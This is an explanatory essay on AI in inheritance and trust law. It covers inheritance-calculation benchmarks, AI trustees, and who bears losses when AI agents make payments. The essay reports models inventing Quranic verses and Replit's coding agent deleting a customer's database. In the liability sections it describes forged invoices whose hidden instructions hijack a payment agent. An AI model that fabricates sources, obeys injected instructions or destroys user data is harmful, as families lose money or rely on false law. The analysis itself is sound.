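Islamic inheritance law is a good test of calculation because it gives close relatives fixed fractions of an estate, so an answer is usually right or wrong. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a paper about an Arabic AI assistant with its own inheritance calculator, lists some of these fractions. A wife receives 1/4 if her husband left no children and 1/8 if he did. Two or more daughters share 2/3 if they have no brothers. Some relatives also block others from inheriting. For example, a son blocks his dead father's brothers.

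The fractions can add up to more than the whole estate. For example, a man might leave $270,000, a wife, both parents and four daughters. Their fixed shares come to

1/8 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 27/24.

A rule called *'awl* then cuts every share in proportion. Dividing the wife's 1/8 by 27/24 gives 1/9, so she receives $30,000 instead of $33,750. Another rule, *radd*, redistributes any surplus when no heir is entitled to the remainder.

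In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), researchers in Qatar gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on published fatwas (religious opinions). The questions came from a contest that Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025) describe in *QIAS 2025*. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would score about 17%. Five of the models scored as follows:

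| Model | Basic questions | Advanced questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| LLaMA 3 (Meta) | 57.8% | 39.8% |
| ALLaM 7B (an Arabic model) | 58.0% | 27.8% |

The weaker models often gave relatives the wrong fraction or misapplied the blocking rules. Some cited Quranic verses that do not exist, which could make a family more confident in a wrong answer. In *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025), three strong models voted on each answer. The vote was 92.7% accurate at best, so at least 7% of the answers were still wrong.

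A model can pick the right option without being able to work out the case. Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, therefore made models solve 500 cases step by step. An existing inheritance calculator had produced the correct answers, and experts added explanations. The score for each case is

0.3H + 0.3S + 0.1A + 0.3F.

H measures whether the model identified the right heirs, S whether it gave them the right initial shares, A whether it recognised the need for *'awl* or *radd*, and F whether the final distribution was right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.901, while all five open models scored below 0.45.

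Gemini scored 0.901, but it got the heirs, initial shares and adjustment all correct in only 372 of the 500 cases, or 74%. In 110 of the other cases, it made a mistake about the heirs before working out the shares.

The scoring is also lenient, because it accepts any share within 0.1 of the correct one. On the $270,000 estate, that allows an error of up to $27,000 in each relative's share. A model that left out *'awl* would assign the family $303,750, which is more than the man left. Each share would still count as correct, so the model would lose only the 0.1 for the adjustment and score 0.9.

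Some of the mistakes are easy to make. In one case, a person was survived by a mother, a father and four half-sisters on the mother's side, along with more distant relatives. The half-sisters inherit nothing because the father is alive, but they still reduce the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6. Some models quoted the verse that gives her 1/3 but did not apply the exception in the same verse. With a $180,000 estate, this error would give her $60,000 instead of $30,000, and the father would receive $30,000 less.

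Sixteen teams then competed on the same kind of case. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight of them, with scores from 0.742 to 0.935. The winning system, described in *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026), looked up relevant material from 100,000 artificial cases and used ordinary code to check the model's output. Another team scored 0.931 by having a language model extract the relatives from the question and an ordinary program apply the law. A team that used GPT-5.4 Thinking for everything scored 0.84.

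The most promising design for a real family has a language model list the relatives and an ordinary program calculate the shares. If the list is right, a properly written program will get the arithmetic right every time. The family can check the list before anyone receives money, and they are much more likely to notice a missing half-sister than a wrong fraction.

These contests left out some of the cases where a family most needs help, such as an unborn child, a missing heir or several deaths in succession. They also followed only the majority view among Islamic jurists. The models were older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may do better.

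### Interpreting a will

A woman's will might leave "my money" to a nephew and everything else to a niece. If she died with $20,000 in the bank and $80,000 in shares, the nephew receives $20,000 if "money" means cash and $100,000 if it includes investments. The executor can use a language model to explain both readings but still has to choose one.

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text, and some have consulted language models about it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers with people's answers to similar questions. The two were at best moderately correlated, which the researchers consider too weak for decisions this important. A will can be harder to interpret, because the executor may need to know what one particular person meant. If her relatives often heard her call her whole portfolio "my money", they have better evidence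 of what she meant by the phrase than any model trained on other people's writing.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. *Caveat Lector* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Kolt's finding that GPT-3's answers about contracts were very sensitive to how he worded the questions but not to the language of the contracts. GPT-3 is long out of date, but *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* cites 2025 research that found more advanced models, such as GPT-4, also gave inconsistent answers to slightly reworded questions about Islam. There appears to be no published experiment on how language models interpret wills.

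An executor could test the model by asking whether "my money" includes the shares, and then whether it excludes them. If the model says yes both times, its answer depends on how she worded the question. She could then change the phrase to "my money in the bank" in the text she gives the model, which ought to change the answer. Passing both tests would not prove that the model's interpretation is correct, but failing either would be a good reason to ignore it.

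Lawyers have also trusted AI systems too much. In *How Artificial Intelligence Affects Estate Planning in 2026* (Beyer and Perry, 2026), Beyer says that hundreds of lawyers and judges have cited cases or rules that AI systems made up, and that some fines have exceeded $30,000. An executor without legal training would be even less likely to notice an invented case.

The Alaska court system has tried a more limited use of AI, a chatbot called AVA that answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot draws only on the court's web pages and links to them in each answer. It cannot review a will, give legal advice or predict the outcome of a case.

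Even this took much longer than planned. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) describes more than a year of design work, and Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions* quotes a consultant who had expected the project to take three months. AVA opened in January 2026, according to *Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) from NACM, an association of court managers.

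*February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026) reports that the team began with 91 test questions and later kept 15 for continued checks. If a chatbot got 5% of typical questions wrong, 15 random questions would have a 46% chance of revealing no errors, compared with about 1% for 91. The team chose its 15 questions rather than drawing them at random, so these odds don't apply exactly, but so few questions can still miss many errors. The court says it may have outsiders audit AVA's answers and publish the results, which would be better evidence.

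### What 46/80ths of a hotel company was worth

A correct fraction can produce an unfair division. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker*, a man left shares in a hotel company, with 46/80ths going to his wife and the remaining 34/80ths to five other people. Another man later inherited the wife's part. The court made the trustees sell the shares instead of transferring 46/80ths of them to him.

The trust's holding was worth about £3 million, so if every eightieth were valued equally, he would get £1,725,000 and the others £1,275,000. But his shares would let him outvote everyone else. If buyers pay 30% less for shares without control, the other five would hold shares worth £892,500. If the holding as a whole kept its value, his shares would be worth £2,107,500, or about 70% of the total, and he would gain £382,500 at the others' expense.

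Brown explains that a beneficiary can normally demand his share of property that is easy to divide. The court held that this right did not override the trustees' duty to treat the beneficiaries equally.

If the trustees had asked an AI system to transfer 46/80ths of the shares, it could have made the transfer correctly and still caused the unfair result. To advise against the transfer, it would have needed to know that equal treatment took priority and that control was valuable. To estimate the loss, it would also have needed to know the company's voting rules and what a buyer might pay for a minority stake.

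Others could check such an answer, because a valuer can estimate the price of control and the five beneficiaries could take the trustees to court. *Duker* is therefore closer to a calculation than Brown's account suggests. Once the court had decided that each eightieth should be worth the same, nobody had to judge which heir deserved the money more.

### A request for money at 2 a.m.

A request from a beneficiary with an addiction is much harder to judge. In pro-manchester's *A relationship of Logic and Life* (2026), a trust practitioner describes one who also has money troubles and sends several late-night requests. Suppose he is the grandmother's older grandchild, now 24, and he writes at 2 a.m. that he will be evicted unless the trust sends him $3,000 for rent.

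If an heir with a drug addiction asks for rent money, an AI trustee would need to know whether he owes the rent, whether he is in treatment and what he did with the last payment. It could ask for the lease and pay the landlord directly, as a careful person might. But this would free any money he had set aside for rent, which he might spend on drugs. A refusal could leave him homeless, which might make his addiction worse. Someone has to compare these risks, and his bank records won't show which is greater.

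He might also keep asking until the AI approved his request, as the players in the Freysa game did. The trust could avoid this by having ordinary software collect his messages for a single decision the next day.

If the AI system refused to pay the grandson, he would find it hard to challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it. Even if the system gave an explanation, it might not describe how the system reached the decision. His sister could object to a payment because it would leave less for her, but she might have no right to see the medical information used to justify it.

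The practitioner worries that an algorithm would treat everyone identically. This is fair criticism of a program that divides money equally, but a language model can take differences into account if it knows about them. The article's better argument is that families never write down much of what matters, such as years of caring for a parent or a quarrel that two brothers settled in private. A long-serving trustee may know these things, but a trust company employee who took over the file last month may not.

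More information would not settle every choice. The article also mentions a trust that pays for fertility treatment (IVF) and has to choose between families. Suppose the trust can afford one treatment. One couple has a 40% chance of a child and can try again next year, while the other has a 25% chance and no time left. Software could rank the applications once somebody had decided whether a better chance of a birth this year matters more than giving a couple their only chance, but that decision is the trustee's job.

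Neither Brown nor the practitioner cites an experiment in which an AI system chose between beneficiaries, or a trust that lets an AI do so. Reyes argues that discretionary trusts are suitable for AI, but without experimental evidence. Researchers could give the same anonymised requests to several experienced trustees and several models. If the trustees often disagreed, researchers could not use the results to identify the right choices, but they could still find decisions that no trustee would defend.

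### The virtual clone trustee

In 2012, Avi Kestenbaum and his co-authors proposed predicting the settlor's decisions instead of relying on the trustee's judgement. Blum, in *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee*, describes their "virtual clone trustee" as a program that would decide as the settlor would have in the same circumstances. Advisers would give the settlor personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, and observe her daily behaviour. Software would then use the data to predict her decisions.

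Personality tests reveal too little to predict what the grandmother would have decided. Myers-Briggs sorts everyone into 16 types, so millions of people share her type, and they would not all agree about paying for a gap year. Her emails and past gifts would be more useful, and a current language model could read them all. But if she rarely faced a particular choice, she left little evidence of how she would make it.

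The program's designers could test it while she was alive. They could ask her to decide 200 imaginary requests, build the program from 150 of her answers and see whether it predicted the other 50. If it got 45 right, its true accuracy on similar requests could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. They should also repeat some questions six months later, because she may answer them differently.

No such test can cover what happens after she dies. Suppose she refused to pay for online degrees because most of them were bad when she was alive. Fifteen years later, her grandchild might want to take an excellent one. A program that copied her past decisions would refuse, while a program that predicted how her views would have changed could only offer a guess. Data from her last years could also reflect dementia or depression, so the designers would have to decide which period of her life to copy.

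A program that copied the grandmother's judgment perfectly could be worse for the beneficiaries than one that copied it poorly. If she disliked her younger grandchild's husband, the program might refuse that grandchild's requests because of him, although a trustee should consider the grandchild's needs and treat both grandchildren fairly. In *Duker*, if the dead man would have wanted his wife's heir to control the hotel, a perfect copy of him would have transferred the shares and broken the rule the court applied.

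The program would be more useful as a source of advice. Settlors often leave a letter of wishes, an informal note that guides the trustees without binding them. A trustee could consult the program in the same way. They might ask how the grandmother had reacted to similar requests, and could reject the program's prediction if circumstances had changed.

### Settling a dispute

Families in dispute can go to court or to arbitration, where a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling. Brown reports that Reyes thinks AI could be of significant benefit as an adjudicator in trust law. Tritt is more doubtful in *The Use of AI-Based Technologies in Arbitrating Trust Disputes*. He argues that an AI decision may be far less beneficial when a case has complex issues, unusual facts and strong emotions, as trust disputes typically do. He thinks AI might usefully assist a human arbitrator but perhaps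 should not replace one.

A New York case, *Matter of Weber*, illustrates the difficulty. Owen Weber accused his aunt, who was his trustee, of keeping a house in the Bahamas for too long and using it for holidays. She said that she spent at least half of each trip on work for the trust. The judge, Schopf (2024), had doubts about her account of her leisure there, but nobody had produced the dates of her trips or a record of the work. The judge found that Weber had not proved a breach of duty.

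An AI arbitrator might have handled part of this case well. Weber's expert had calculated losses from the end of 2004, more than three years before the house, in the judge's view, belonged to the trust. Software that compared the expert's report with the estate records could have found that mistake quickly and requested the missing dates. Deciding whether to believe the aunt would have been harder, although people are often poor at detecting lies too.

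*AI as a Valuation Helper* (2024) quotes the judge's finding that the expert in the same case had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations and could not remember what he had asked it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, by the aunt's law firm, Bond, Schoeneck & King, reports that the judge wants courts to hold a hearing on whether such evidence is admissible before they use it at trial. If an AI system decided a whole dispute, the losing side would need at least the exact instructions, the version of the model and the documents it had read.

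Tritt's article predates the 2026 models, which are much more capable, but better reasoning would not solve the problem of consent. Arbitration normally depends on the parties' agreement, and a young grandchild cannot give it. Local law determines whether the trust document can bind her to arbitration.

His distinction also allows for the use of AI in small, factual disputes. If two adult sisters disagree over $600 of interest, a human arbitrator could cost more than that. They could agree to accept a program's calculation, with a right to ask a person to review it.

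### Trusts for AI companions

A settlor might also leave money for the upkeep of an AI system, such as a chatbot companion she talked to every day. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks US law most likely permits such trusts, as it permits trusts for pets. The traditional rule requires a beneficiary who can enforce the trust. Crawford argues that the rule's real purpose was to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. A chatbot cannot sue if the trustee stops paying for its servers and keeps the money.

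She proposes stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits and a cap on how much money a settlor can tie up. The cap would matter most to the family. If the companion chatbot's price stayed at $20 a month, $6,000 invested at 4% would cover it indefinitely. A settlor who set aside $50,000 would be withholding from her grandchildren $44,000 that wasn't needed to pay for the chatbot.

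## Who bears the loss

An heir who receives too little can ask a court to correct the division. But if the money has gone to a thief or a bankrupt company, there may be nothing left to divide, and the law determines who bears the loss.

Suppose a customer asks her AI agent to arrange a new roof, and $5,000 disappears from her US checking account. This could happen in at least four ways:

- A thief steals her bank password and sends himself the money.
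- A forged invoice tricks the agent into paying the roofer's deposit to a thief.
- The agent misreads her instruction and pays another roofer with almost the same name, who keeps the deposit.
- The agent chooses a roofer within the limits she set, and he goes bankrupt before starting work.

She is $5,000 poorer each time, but her bank has a clear duty to repay her only when a thief uses her stolen password.

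### Unauthorised transfers under Regulation E

Regulation E is the US federal rule that protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account. It covers debit cards and most bank transfers, but generally not wires. Under its definition, quoted in Banker's Compliance Consulting's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit from it.

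An exception removes much of this protection from people who share their passwords. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave an "access device", such as a card or login, to the person who made it. The customer regains the protection by telling the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, holds a customer "fully liable" even if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave (*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, 2016). For example, if she lends her brother her card to withdraw $100 and he takes $5,000, she bears the loss.

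A customer usually loses little from an unauthorised transfer. She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that a thief has her password, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report a theft that appears on her statement within 60 days. If the dispute goes to court, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

| Cause of the $5,000 loss | Result under Regulation E | How settled the law is |
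|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Unauthorised, so the bank repays most of it | Settled for phishing and data breaches |
| Manipulated agent | Either result is arguable | Apparently no court decision |
| Misread instruction | Probably authorised, so the customer pays | Clear for human helpers, untested for AI agents |
| Bad but permitted choice | Authorised, so the customer pays | Settled |

A customer keeps her protection even if a thief tricks her into revealing her password. NAFCU's *CFPB Issues Regulation E FAQs* explains that, in the bureau's view, someone who gives up account details because of fraud has not "furnished" an access device. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) also treat a transfer as unauthorised if the thief used a login stolen in a data breach. This should protect a customer whose password leaks from the company that supplies her agent, since she never gave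 the password to the thief.

### When a forged invoice fools the agent

A prompt injection resembles two kinds of fraud that Regulation E treats differently. If a thief tricks a customer into paying a forged invoice herself, she has authorised the transfer, according to Banker's Compliance Consulting's *Regulation E*. If the thief gets into her account and sends the money, the transfer is unauthorised.

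The bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, so she sent the money herself. It could also argue that the agent's developer made the transfer with a login she had supplied, so the exception would apply. The customer could reply that the thief made the transfer by taking control of her software, and that she gave him neither a login nor any authority. The result may depend on who "initiated" the payment, which is hard to say when the thief's text caused her software to make it.

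Her argument seems stronger when the invoice contains hidden instructions to the agent than when it has a false account number, which could have fooled her too. Hidden instructions are more like breaking into her computer. But a court might not draw this distinction, and no reported decision appears to have addressed it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

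### Mistakes and bad choices

The customer has a weaker case, and probably loses, if the agent simply pays the wrong roofer. She might argue that the commentary doesn't apply because it is about people and software is not a person, but the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself, and if the developer made it through the agent, she had given the developer her login.

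She may be much safer with her bank's own assistant than with Muse, even if both receive the same instruction and make the same mistake. Under the commentary, customers are not liable for erroneous transfers by a bank's employee, and Regulation E requires banks to correct errors they make in carrying out a transfer. An assistant is not an employee, but a bank would struggle to argue that the customer should pay for a mistake by software that the bank designed and ran.

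When the agent makes a bad choice within her limits, Regulation E doesn't help her, because the right person received the right amount. She would be better off with a credit card. Federal law lets customers dispute credit-card charges for services a business never delivered, so she could challenge the deposit to the bankrupt roofer. With a debit card, she would have to rely on the card network's own dispute rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

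Giving an agent a small separate account would limit the user's loss, whoever was liable. Kiplinger relays advice from Aaron Painter, chief executive of the security company Nametag, to give an agent its own checking account with a limited balance.

### The banks' new terms

In autumn 2026, several US banks rewrote their agreements to make customers responsible for outside agents.

| Bank | Date | What the terms provide |
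|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Effective 24 November 2026 | The customer uses an agent at her own risk, and the bank may treat its requests as hers |
| JPMorgan Chase | Effective 1 January 2027 | A customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Citi | Updated in November 2026 | A customer who gives an outside agent access is responsible for what happens through it |
| PNC | Updated in November 2026 | Similar to Citi's terms |

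Section 15 of Wells Fargo's agreement is the most detailed. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says the bank "may" treat an agent's request as the customer's own and can block certain tools. According to National Law Review, the section treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor agents.

The same rule already applied to human delegates. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, a customer authorises everything her delegate does, including transactions she "did not want or intend". But the agreement makes her solely responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law", so by its own terms Regulation E overrides it where the two conflict.

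Section 15 also puts a new burden on customers who want to stop an agent. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the changes, explains that a customer must withdraw the agent's authority in time, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. She remains responsible until the bank receives notice. Wells Fargo told American Banker that it cannot always see when a customer withdraws permission, because she may do so outside the bank's systems.

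Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove she had ordered her agent to stop and it carried on. Regulation E suggests that she would probably still be liable if she had told only the agent. If she had also told the bank, later transfers by the agent would no longer fall under the exception, and the bank would probably have to repay her. She would therefore be safer contacting the bank and changing her password as well as pressing "disconnect" in the agent's app.

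JPMorgan's terms are stricter because they also bar outside agents from logging in with a customer's details. Realtid reports that a customer who lets an agent log in anyway accepts all the risk, even if it does something she did not intend.

Citi's terms go furthest on theft. Realtid, citing TechCrunch, reports that customers bear the loss even if an AI tool leaks their login or a hacker breaks into the tool. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* notes that the new terms do not cover Citi's own AI tools and that PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms. A bank has good reason to treat its own software differently because it has more control over it, but this also gives customers a reason to choose the bank's agent over a competitor's.

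Shops are taking the same approach. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target now treats purchases made by a customer's AI agent as authorised by the customer.

### Why a contract cannot remove the protection

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, does not let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. Otherwise, every bank could put a waiver in its standard terms, and customers would have to accept it to open an account. According to a National Law Review article on the CFPB's 2021 guidance, a bank also cannot use a customer's negligence to increase her liability, or rely on an agreement that waives Regulation E's protections.

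Citi would therefore find it hard to enforce its reported terms on hacking against a consumer whose password was stolen from an AI company. Even if sharing the password was careless and broke the agreement, the thief's transfer was still unauthorised. The bank could close her account, but it would still have to refund the stolen money.

The new terms change much less when an agent pays the wrong roofer, because Regulation E probably leaves that loss with the customer anyway. They may have the most effect when someone tricks the agent with a forged invoice, because the law there is unclear and a customer may not complain if the terms say she authorised everything. A court would still have to apply the statutory definition of an unauthorised transfer, whatever the contract calls it.

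Evidence can matter as much as the definition. The March 2026 version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions "binding and conclusive" unless they contain an obvious error. Those records may show only that somebody used her login. If they could settle whether she authorised a payment, the bank would no longer have to prove that she did, and a contract should not be able to remove that protection either.

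Courts may have few chances to decide these questions. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and has customers give up class actions. JPMorgan's March agreement also requires arbitration for most disputes. An arbitrator's decision about one customer's $5,000 would not bind anyone else. Regulators and state attorneys general can still go to court because they did not sign the agreements. The banks also recognise that the law is incomplete. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, a paper based on a 2025 symposium, has a chapter on how far existing rules cover these payments and where the gaps are.

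### American Express's promise

A company can protect customers more than the law requires. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit-card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI agents. Such protection matters because a customer who gives an agent her card may struggle to claim that a purchase was unauthorised. US credit-card law generally limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it treats a purchase as authorised if the agent had either actual or apparent authority, so a shop's reasonable belief that the agent could buy something may count against her.

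The value of the promise depends on whether a customer has to use an agent connected through American Express, as Muse can be, and what proof she needs of her original instruction. It also depends on whether "incorrect" covers a poor choice as well as the wrong item. Buying brown tiles instead of grey ones is plainly an error, but an agent that pays $400 more for the grey tiles than another shop charges may have followed every instruction.

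American Express could decide that the extra business is worth the cost of refunds. If a card company earned 2% on each purchase, the fees from 50 purchases of $5,000 would pay for one full refund. But American Express can change a voluntary promise for future purchases, whereas a bank cannot opt out of Regulation E.

### When an agent's purchase binds its user

Getting the money back does not necessarily cancel the purchase. If the agent signs a contract with the wrong roofer, the customer's card company might refund her deposit while the roofer still claims she owes it.

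American law recognised contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or saw the terms. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises these contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

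The customer would probably be bound if she told her agent to hire a roofer and it accepted a $5,000 offer. The outcome is less clear if she told it only to collect quotes and it accepted the offer anyway. The roofer could argue that she set the agent to work and gave it her payment details, so he had good reason to believe it could agree to a price. She could reply that he should have asked, particularly if the agent had told him she was still comparing offers.

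UETA's rule for mistakes was written for a person dealing directly with a company's software. If she makes an error and the software gave her no chance to correct it, she can sometimes cancel the transaction. She has to report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The rule helps someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page, but it is unclear whether it helps someone whose own AI agent made the error.

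The best-known case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange with too few prices for ether, a crypto asset. B2C2's program then used the emergency price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. It sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

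Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. Under the law of mistake, that argument depended on whether B2C2 had known that the other side would never willingly trade at that price. The majority held that because the programs did only what they were programmed to do, the court should look at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had not known that such a mistake would occur, so the contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought of those prices, and such a trader would have recognised the mistake at once.

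The majority's test is difficult to apply to a language model, because its programmers do not choose its reply to a particular roofer. A court that looked at what OpenAI's engineers knew about the $5,000 deposit would find they knew nothing. Mance's approach seems more workable. If the agent offered $50,000 for a $5,000 roof, the court could ask whether an honest roofer would have realised something had gone wrong. However, a Singapore decision does not bind American courts.

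### What the developer might owe

Developers usually use contracts to limit what they will pay for losses. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms, both from 2025, capped liability at 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a small firm that pays $30 a month could claim at most $360 of a $5,000 loss. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but that depended on his goodwill.

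Claims outside the contract are possible but difficult. In many states, a buyer cannot use product liability law to recover a purely financial loss, so a lost deposit is harder to recover than the damage from a house fire caused by a faulty boiler. The customer has a better case if the developer made a specific promise. For example, if it advertised that its agent never pays without approval, and the agent paid the roofer without asking her, she could argue that the advertisement was deceptive.

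Regulation E can also apply to companies that are not banks. A company takes on many of the bank's duties if it issues a customer an access device for her bank account and has no agreement with her bank about that access. A wallet company that gave her a new card or code for the account might be covered, but a developer that only stored her existing password probably would not be, because it did not issue an access device.

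PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A good economic argument for this is that the developer can repair the fault, while the customer can only stop using the agent. A developer with 100,000 customers could also cover a $5,000 loss by charging each of them five cents.

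The instructions are hard to prove because the bank may see only the payment. The developer may have the full conversation, but the customer would then have to get her evidence from the company she is claiming against. A signed mandate would help if it named the roofer and the amount. It would not help much with an instruction such as "find someone good", which people could reasonably interpret differently. Some payments need a rule on liability agreed in advance, and IBTimes UK reports that Bank of America is developing protocols to determine who would be liable for payments authorised by AI.

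### A trustee's own money

A trustee who breaches his duty may have to repay the trust from his own savings. Suppose the grandmother's son lets an agent pay school fees, and it sends $5,000 to the wrong account. If he gave it unlimited access and never looked at the statements, a court could order him to replace the money. If he had capped the payments, checked the agent's work and acted quickly when it failed, he might not have breached his duty. The trust would then bear the loss, and his children would have $5,000 less for their education.

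The trust may also have less protection from its bank. According to CFPB (2016), Regulation E does not cover an account that a financial institution holds under a "bona fide trust agreement", and the bureau leaves the meaning of that phrase to state or other law. The exclusion most clearly applies to a trust that the bank manages. An account the son opened as trustee is harder to classify, so he should ask the bank in writing whether Regulation E covers it before he connects an agent. Wells Fargo generally makes online access view-only for the trust accounts it manages, which reduces the risk.

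A trust document can relieve a trustee of some liability. In FFI Practitioner, the lawyer Matthew Erskine describes how this could leave nobody answerable for an AI system's decision, which he calls a "fiduciary vacuum". In his example, a trust company administers a trust that owns a family business. The trust document gives investment decisions to a separate "trust director" who owes no fiduciary duty. It also excuses the trustee from most liability and keeps the trust secret from the beneficiaries. The director lets an AI system sell investments without anyone reviewing the sales, and the family loses money.

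Each person then has a defence, because the director owed no duty and the trustee only followed the director's instructions. The software cannot be sued. The beneficiaries do not know that the trust exists, so they do not know they have lost anything. Erskine also worries that people check an AI system's recommendations less carefully when they face no consequences for accepting bad ones.

The statutes Erskine cites support parts of this account. Delaware lets a trust document restrict or eliminate many of a trustee's duties. The document cannot excuse "wilful misconduct", but Delaware limits that term to malicious conduct or an attempt to defraud or gain an unconscionable advantage. A trust document could therefore free a trustee from liability for recklessly ignoring an AI system's mistakes. Erskine also reports that Tennessee has removed good faith from the duties that a trust document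 cannot override.

Other parts of the law are less permissive than his example suggests. Delaware treats a person who directs a trustee's investments as a fiduciary unless the trust document provides otherwise. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law that Erskine also cites, goes further. It generally gives a trust director the same duties as a trustee, and it forbids a trustee to follow a direction if doing so would be wilful misconduct. Delaware's statute allows secrecy "for a period of time", which fits poorly with a permanently secret trust, although the period could be long.

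This gap in liability is therefore possible in some states, but only if someone puts several unusual terms in the same document. Erskine doesn't say how many trusts contain all of them, and he describes no case in which an AI system caused a loss in one. A settlor can avoid the gap by making the director a fiduciary, keeping the trustee liable for gross negligence and requiring annual accounts for at least one adult who is independent of both. The accounts matter most, because a right to sue is of little use to someone who never hears about the loss.

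### Two proposals for sharing the loss

Insurance could pay the customer without a long argument about who was at fault. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies published one proposal for doing this, the Agentic Risk Standard (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

The standard separates jobs by whether the agent needs the customer's money. If a customer hires an agent to write a report, the fee stays in escrow until somebody has verified the work, so she can lose little more than the fee. If the agent has to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars, it needs the money before anyone can check the result. For such a job, the company supplying the agent would have to post collateral, and an underwriter could promise, for a premium, to repay the customer if the agent failed.

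Hua and colleagues propose a narrower scheme, "verifiable agent insurance", which pays when an agent's actions break a promise that software can check. The developer might promise that its agent will pay only the accounts on a list. The developer sets the payout for a broken promise in advance and puts money into a reserve controlled by a program on a blockchain. A customer who thinks the promise was broken posts a bond and makes a claim. An independent verifier then compares the promise with a record of what the agent did.

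If the claim succeeds, the customer gets the payout and her bond back. If it fails, the developer keeps the bond, which discourages people from making claims they expect to lose. The developer has three days to produce its record and loses automatically if the record is missing or altered. This partly solves the problem of getting evidence from the company on the other side of the dispute.

The scheme would work well for the forged invoice if the thief's account was not on the list. It would be less useful for the payment to the wrong roofer if both roofers were on the list, and no use for the roofer who went bankrupt. The payout also might not match the loss. If the developer had set it at $1,000, the customer would still be $4,000 short.

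A fixed payout also creates an opportunity for fraud. A customer could hide an instruction in her own invoice, have the agent send money to a friend, and then claim the payout for the broken promise. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when its user tries to trick it. That gives developers a strong reason to improve their agents, but they would need to keep the payout low enough that tricking the agent isn't worthwhile.

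The two proposals also differ in how they set a price. Verifiable agent insurance lets the developer choose the payout and the size of the reserve, with no premium based on measured risk. In one of the paper's examples, the reserve is 1 ether and each payout is 0.1 ether, so after ten claims the next customer would have to wait for the developer to add money. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, an underwriter would set a premium, but the researchers acknowledge that calculating it accurately is the main obstacle.

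A simple premium can be calculated as

premium = pL ÷ (1 − c),

where p is the expected number of covered losses per year, L is the payout for each, and c is the share of the premium that goes on costs and profit. If a household's agent makes 360 payments a year and loses $5,000 once in every 20,000 payments, p is 0.018 and the expected loss is $90. With c at 30%, the premium is about $129. A household that earned an extra $360 a year from a savings agent would still keep $231. But if the agent made such mistakes once in every 5,000 payments, the premium would rise to $514 and the household would be better off without the agent.

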